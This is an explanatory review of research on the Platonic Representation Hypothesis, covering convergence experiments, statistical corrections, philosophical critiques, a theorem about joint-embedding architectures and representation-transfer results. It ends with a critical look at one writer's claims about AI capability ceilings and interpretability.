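**Simplicity.** A very large network could fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that deep networks tend towards simple fits and that this tendency grows with size, which leaves fewer likely outcomes. The earlier results on effective rank support this only partly, because they were about the number of layers rather than size in general. Two representations can also be equally simple without being the same.

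None of the 2024 experiments varied these causes one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes or whether all three are needed.

### The argument from an idealised world

Huh and colleagues use a simplified world of separate events to show how models could converge on reality and not just on each other. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. One network receives only the pictures, and another only the descriptions.

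Both networks use contrastive learning. In this version of it, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It compares two observations by their dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in their representations and adds up the results. With ideal training, the dot product for observations a and b equals

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

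P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, while P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each on its own. The logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information, is positive if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance and negative if less often.

Suppose lightning makes up 10% of observations and thunder another 10%. By chance, 1% of nearby pairs would be lightning with thunder, but suppose the actual figure is 5%. The ratio is 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. Every event has exactly one picture and one description, so the percentages are the same whether one counts pictures or descriptions. Both networks must therefore give this pair a similarity of 1.6 plus a constant. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so their representations have the same pattern of similarities even though the networks have never received the same input.

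The reasoning is sound, but several of its assumptions don't hold in the real world. Pictures and descriptions rarely correspond one to one. Writers leave out what is obvious, so words occur together at different rates from the things they name. The proof also requires enough data, successful training and probabilities that vary smoothly enough, a condition Huh and colleagues call "somewhat strict". It covers only contrastive learning, while the language models in the experiment had learned by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that this kind of training captures similar statistics, and they present the representation their proof describes as one candidate for what models converge on.

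They tested the idea on real colour data. From a set of small photographs, they calculated how often different colours occur within four pixels of each other, then placed colours that often occur together close to one another. The resulting layout was similar to a standard map of how people perceive colour, and so were the layouts from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. This is encouraging, but colour is a favourable case because colour words correspond unusually directly to what a camera records.

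### What the authors concede

Some information exists in only one modality. Huh and colleagues give the example of watching a total solar eclipse, which words may never fully convey. A reviewer gave them the opposite example, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to express in a picture. Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models agree only as far as their inputs share information and their capacities allow.

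A further experiment supports this version. The researchers had a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of images to various lengths. The longer the description, the better the language models matched the vision models. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong, partly because Wikipedia captions overlap heavily with the pictures they describe.

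The authors haven't seen this convergence in every field. Robotics, for example, has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the supply of data. A system with one narrow job, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, may work best with shortcuts that no other system shares. The hypothesis therefore applies only to systems trained to do many things well. Cheung leaves out this restriction in his one-line summary, which begins "As all models continue to improve".

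Models may also be alike because the people who build them make similar choices. AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. This is the most serious of the conceded limits because these choices could make models more similar regardless of what the world is like. Comparing vision models with language models reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, since most of the models of both kinds were transformers from the same research community.

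Finally, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" leaves open whether the gap between its alignment score of 0.16 and a perfect score is mostly noise or reflects major differences between the models.

### Telling a language model to see or hear

Some of that gap may come from how researchers extract a language model's representations. In the 2024 experiment, each model processed a caption once and wrote nothing. For *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) had the model continue writing from the caption and averaged its internal vectors over the new text. (The lead author is Sophie Wang, not the Tongzhou Wang of the earlier paper.)

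They mainly tested Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters trained only on text, using three prompts. One told the model to imagine seeing what a caption described, another told it to imagine hearing it, and the third had no sensory cue. After the model had written 128 tokens, they compared its representations with those of DINOv2, trained only on images, and BEATs, trained only on sounds. They measured similarity with the mutual nearest-neighbour score on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures and 975 captioned sound clips.

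Writing a continuation raised the scores even without a cue. A cue to see raised the match with the vision model further and lowered the match with the sound model, and a cue to hear did the reverse. When the model read the prompt but wrote nothing, adding a cue lowered the scores, so the improvement came from the writing.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice inside an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When instructed to see, the model wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the nearest neighbours were other foods, as they were for the vision model.

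The researchers ran several controls:

- They removed the sensory words from the model's writing but kept its meaning. The match with both the vision and sound models dropped.
- They added ten random visual words to each caption. The match with the vision model fell, and it fell further when they used only the random words.
- They had the model rewrite its visual descriptions as sounds, and its descriptions of sounds as sights. Each rewrite moved the representations towards the model for the new sense.
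- They replaced the instruction with a phrase such as "they imagined seeing". The scores were much lower, which suggests that the effect depends on the model following an instruction.

The team found similar effects in other language models. The match generally improved as texts lengthened to 256 tokens, but could fall again by 512 as the writing drifted off the subject.

The controls show that the descriptions have to suit the scene, but they don't support the title's suggestion that the model perceives something. A simpler explanation is that the model writes itself a more visual caption, and the 2024 paper had already found that more detailed captions give higher scores. The method fails when the model misinterprets the caption. One caption, "MOLA map of Suess", refers to a map of Mars. Without a cue, the model correctly explained the instrument that made such maps. When cued to see, it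 wrote about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and its match with the vision model got worse.

Wang and her co-authors also tested whether the instruction had any practical use. A second language model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, about 55 more correct answers. In their example, the question was whether a winter scene with skaters existed as a painting. The model answered correctly by recalling the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp, which has more to do with general knowledge than with vision.

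The experiment does strengthen one part of the case for convergence. Wang and colleagues point out that scores from a single reading of a caption underestimate how similar language and vision models can be.

### Hallucination, bias and safety

If the hypothesis is right, text should help train vision models, and images should help train language models. The 2024 paper cites a report by OpenAI that training on images improved a model's performance on text. Cheung and his co-authors also conclude that larger models and more data should be enough to make representations converge, although some training methods would do this much more efficiently than others.

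Huh and colleagues expect that larger models may hallucinate (produce false statements) less, because a model with a more accurate picture of reality should make fewer errors about it. This depends on future training data being diverse and losing little information about the world, which they acknowledge may not happen. They did not test the prediction. It also assumes that a network's more accurate internal representation carries over to what it writes, which the similarity scores don't measure.

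Their prediction about bias is more limited: they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their training data less, but still reproduce them. If 70% of the nurses in a dataset are women, for instance, a small model might describe nurses as women 90% of the time, and a larger one closer to 70%.

Cheung's website has nothing on AI safety, risk or governance, and a web search found no talk, interview or post where he addresses them.

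## Where critics disagree and what later tests found

Most critics of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis accept that trained networks resemble one another to some degree. They dispute whether the resemblance grows as models improve, how far it extends beyond captioned pictures, and what explains it.

### Is the growth in similarity real?

A similarity score can rise even when two models have not become more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways this happens as models grow. Larger models have wider layers, so each representation is a longer list of numbers. When the lists are long and the inputs few, even unrelated representations match to some extent under CKA. Larger models also have more layers, so the usual search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

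To correct for both effects, Gröger and his co-authors shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search over layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. Scores below the threshold count as zero. For the rest,

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

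Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.42. The large model's raw score is a quarter higher, but both corrected scores are about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 2024 picture-and-caption test. For each measure, they calculated how the score correlated with the language model's ability.

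| Measure | What it compares | Correlation, raw | Correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities between inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | Which inputs are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.45 means that ability accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the scores, down from three quarters. The neighbour-based score kept its trend, but the models did not agree on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. They say this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

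The correction weakens the 2024 paper only to a limited extent, because the paper relied on the neighbour-based score and reported only a very weak trend with CKA. But the claim now depends on one family of measures. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, likewise note that the link between performance and similarity holds only for neighbour overlap. They also question the explanation based on width, because a wider network has more room to keep attributes such as colour and size apart, which could make its representations genuinely more like another network's. This is a fair challenge to the theory but a weaker one to the correction, which shuffles real representations rather than assuming they are random numbers.

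*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Aristotelian version is too narrow. Gröger's team had compared a local measure, based on which inputs are near each other, with global measures that depend on exact distances, so the measures differed in two ways at once. *What Converges* uses a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs into one tree, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also grew with the models' capacity.

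The tree is only partly global, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, which makes at least half of its links local. When You and colleagues also required distances to agree, the trend flattened, but their requirement was very strict. At the middle of their three settings, a shared link counts for 37% of its full value if the two distances differ by 1%, and for almost nothing if they differ by 10%. Their results show that models don't converge on exact distances, but they don't rule out a looser agreement.

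A cleaner test would compare models of the same width and depth that differ only in the amount of training data, so that neither distortion could raise the better model's score. If CKA still rose with ability, the convergence would extend beyond nearest neighbours.

### Do pictures and text carry the same information?

Alexei Efros objects that the Wikipedia captions overlap heavily with their pictures. His broader point, he told Quanta Magazine, is that most of what people encounter in the world has features that are hard to translate, which is why they visit museums instead of settling for the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, also warned in the magazine that a result from one dataset may not hold for a more unusual one.

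Phillip Isola replied that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals", and that differences between models explain less than their similarities do. He finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. This is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it doesn't answer Efros, because researchers who look mainly at cases where models agree can't tell how common agreement is.

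Models can resemble one another without captions. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models that represent the surroundings of atoms in very similar ways, despite differences in design and data. But all seven work with the same kind of information, so the finding doesn't show whether pictures and text converge.

Researchers could test Efros's objection by pairing each picture with text that covers the same subject but doesn't describe the picture, such as a painting with an essay about the painter's life. The objection would be much weaker if better models still matched more closely on such pairs. If they didn't, the 2024 result would mainly apply to pictures paired with captions.

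Huh, Cheung and their co-authors also cite the resemblance between brains and artificial networks as evidence of convergence. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, accepts convergence as the default but lists places where it fails. Networks account for only about half of the variation in how neurons respond in IT, a high-level visual area, and that share has barely changed in ten years. Mineault also cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks with more than about 70% accuracy at classifying images predicted these neurons' responses less well than less accurate ones did.

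The method may partly explain the plateau. Han, Poggio and Cheung had found that one AlexNet predicted a second AlexNet no better than it predicted a monkey's brain, so a middling score doesn't prove a difference in design. But a fixed limit on scores would not explain a decline.

Mineault also describes work by Muzellec and Kar (2026), who reversed the usual test by predicting the activity of a network's units from brain activity. This was harder than predicting brain activity from the network, which suggests that networks represent features that the brain does not. Networks trained to resist small, misleading changes to an image were easier to predict, so some of the extra features may be fragile.

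Other researchers have found a small set of dimensions that brains and many networks share. Mineault thinks both findings can be true, because common similarity measures mostly reflect the few dimensions that vary most and are barely affected by the many minor ones. If the hypothesis held exactly for the brain, neuroscientists could wait for AI models to improve. That view would gain support if the best vision models began to predict IT neurons better again, and lose support if they kept getting worse at it.

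### What are the models converging on?

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that different networks share a structure but deny that this reveals the fundamental structure of reality. They first object that the 2024 paper poorly defines what representations are supposed to converge on. The paper describes a probability distribution over events in the world, written P(Z). They argue that representations can't converge on P(Z), because a distribution that produces events is not a representation of them. Knowledge of P(Z) might be a representation, but they say the paper doesn't explain what such knowledge would be.

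Ramidi and Scharp themselves set out an answer from the 2024 mathematics. In the idealised world, the networks converge on a precise target, whatever one calls it. The target is a table showing how much more often than chance each pair of events occurs together.

Their objections about reality are harder to answer. English and Portuguese language models place "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", and vision models would do much the same with pictures, yet dragons don't exist. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been cooled and cold to one that has been warmed, so "hot" partly describes the person who feels it. A defender could reply that stories and drawings are events in the world too, but then the models may be converging on what people write, draw and feel, which is a smaller claim than the name "Platonic" suggests.

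In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a different objection, based on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs trigger an internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse triggers it in error, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there is no error. Two networks could have identical patterns of similarity under either reading, so a similarity score can't show which reading is correct.

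The critics accept that the hypothesis has a more modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model and nothing follows about the nature of reality. They argue that researchers who want to support a stronger claim would have to show which parts of a network use a representation and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest a more concrete target, the list of attributes that each object has. On this view, a network represents a lemon roughly as a sum of directions for attributes such as "yellow", "sour" and "fruit". When they rewrote each representation as a combination of a few such features, the features often matched across modalities better than the full representations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as would be expected if they were estimating the same thing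 from limited data. This could explain why models trained on more data are more alike.

### A theorem about training pairs

Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang proved a version of the platonic representation hypothesis for deep linear networks, a simplified kind that theorists study, in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* gave a mathematical proof for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a design that LeCun has long promoted. A JEPA learns to give two views of the same thing similar representations, while a second part of the training rule stops it from giving everything the same representation.

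The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and a picture or caption always identifies exactly one of them.
- The networks for the different modalities train on the same pairs of states.
- Training finds the best possible solution, as if data were unlimited.
- That solution is unique, apart from rotation.

Under these conditions, networks that never receive each other's type of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. A rotation turns all the representations together without changing any distance between them, so every input keeps the same neighbours. The short proof replaces each picture and caption with the state it shows. This makes the two training problems identical, so they have the same solutions.

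The choice of pairs therefore matters. Balestriero and LeCun define good views as separate observations of the same scene, such as two people's captions for one photograph. Two fragments of a single caption are bad views because they also share its wording, so the network uses part of its representation for wording that has no counterpart in the picture. They argue that ordinary language models have a similar problem, since the beginning of a document and its next word share an author and a style. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this last claim, which is a prediction.

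They tested it by training text networks of the same design on the same texts, changing only the training method. The texts came from 940 million web images. The researchers compared each network with the vision model DINOv2 on the 2024 benchmark.

| Text model | Parameters | Mutual nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
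| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-word prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, bad views | 109 million | 0.088 |

The good-view network outscored language models over 600 times its size. In a smaller run, it reached a score of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-word prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million. The paper's figure of 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison. It may overstate the saving, because the researchers did not score the next-word network earlier, and it could have reached 0.109 sooner. Each good-view sample also contained three texts, so the saving in text was 14-fold.

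A bigger concern is that an AI captioner that can see the images wrote two of the three texts for each one, and its vision component had been trained on pictures paired with text. When the researchers replaced its captions with a text-only paraphrase in a smaller test, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with the large language models therefore depends on indirect help from vision, but the comparison between training methods doesn't, because those networks all had the same texts. One additional training run with a different setting reached only 0.121, although the average of all four runs was still 0.168.

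Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that no experiment fully met the theorem's assumptions. Real captions leave things out, and DINOv2 trains on crops of a single photograph, which are bad views. In a test with video, DINOv2's representations were more similar to those of a network trained on crops of one frame than to those of a network trained on different frames of the same clip. Some of the similarity between models may therefore come from similar training methods rather than from the world.

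The theorem makes convergence more plausible in principle but weakens the original explanation for it. Huh and colleagues emphasised scale, while these results suggest that what a network learns to treat as the same matters at least as much. To help settle the question, researchers could train large image and text networks on good views from video and human descriptions, with no AI captioner. If scores rose far above 0.18, poor training pairs were the main obstacle. If they stalled, Efros would have a stronger case that pictures and text contain different information.

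### Moving a representation between language models

Similarity scores can't show whether one model can use another's representation. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model answers "Berlin". The team replaced that model's internal vector for "Germany" with a converted version of a second model's vector for "France". The transfer had worked if the answer changed to "Paris".

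The conversion was simple:

new vector = recipient's average + s × R × (donor's vector − donor's average)

R is a rotation or reflection, and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. The team calculated both directly from fewer than 5,000 facts already encoded in both models, without training either model further.

Across 20 pairings of 12 models, the median success rate was 41%. When the researchers inserted the recipient's own vector for "France", the rate was 55%, so the foreign vector worked about three quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible conversions rarely did better than rotation, and a small trained network did worse in 11 of the 20 pairings. Going through a third model preserved a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. The swap also recovered 18% of the facts that a recipient had stored but failed to recall.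 McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, had reported a similar result for small, separately trained transformers.

This is close to the evidence that Landau and Keren asked for, because the receiving model uses the representation to retrieve an answer. The result also goes beyond shared neighbours, since a rotation preserves distances. It is consistent with the findings of Gröger, who compared vision with language, because here every model had learned from text and a converted vector only had to be close enough to retrieve the right answer. The experiment tested only factual recall, and its success rates don't show whether models are becoming more interchangeable as they improve.

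### Trask's conclusions about AI safety

Two days after Cheng's post, Trask (2026) drew much larger conclusions from it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. Trask argues that if different networks keep learning the same things, then training gathers a limited stock of concepts, and AI capabilities will probably level off when the stock runs out. The worst risks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, would then be smaller than many safety researchers fear. Trask compares a self-improving system to an oil rig that becomes more efficient but can't create more oil. Trask also expects interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, to become solvable, so that developers could remove dangerous abilities.

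Trask makes these claims conditional on the hypothesis being true, but even then they don't follow from the experiment. The "99.99%" figure for how many of the same neurons labs recreate is Trask's own. Cheng and colleagues measured a 41% success rate on simple facts, and they needed a rotation, which mixes the values of many neurons, so the neurons themselves did not have to match.

The argument about self-improvement has a larger gap. Today's models may share concepts because they learned from similar human writing, which doesn't limit what future systems could discover by experiment or reasoning. The danger also doesn't require infinite intelligence, because a system could reach a ceiling and still be far more capable than people.

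The case for interpretability is somewhat better, since the swap shows that researchers can find and move the representation of a country or author. Removing a dangerous ability is harder, because it may depend on many representations and on the steps that combine them. A direct test would be to locate such an ability in one model, use the rotation to find it in another, and remove it there without damaging anything else.
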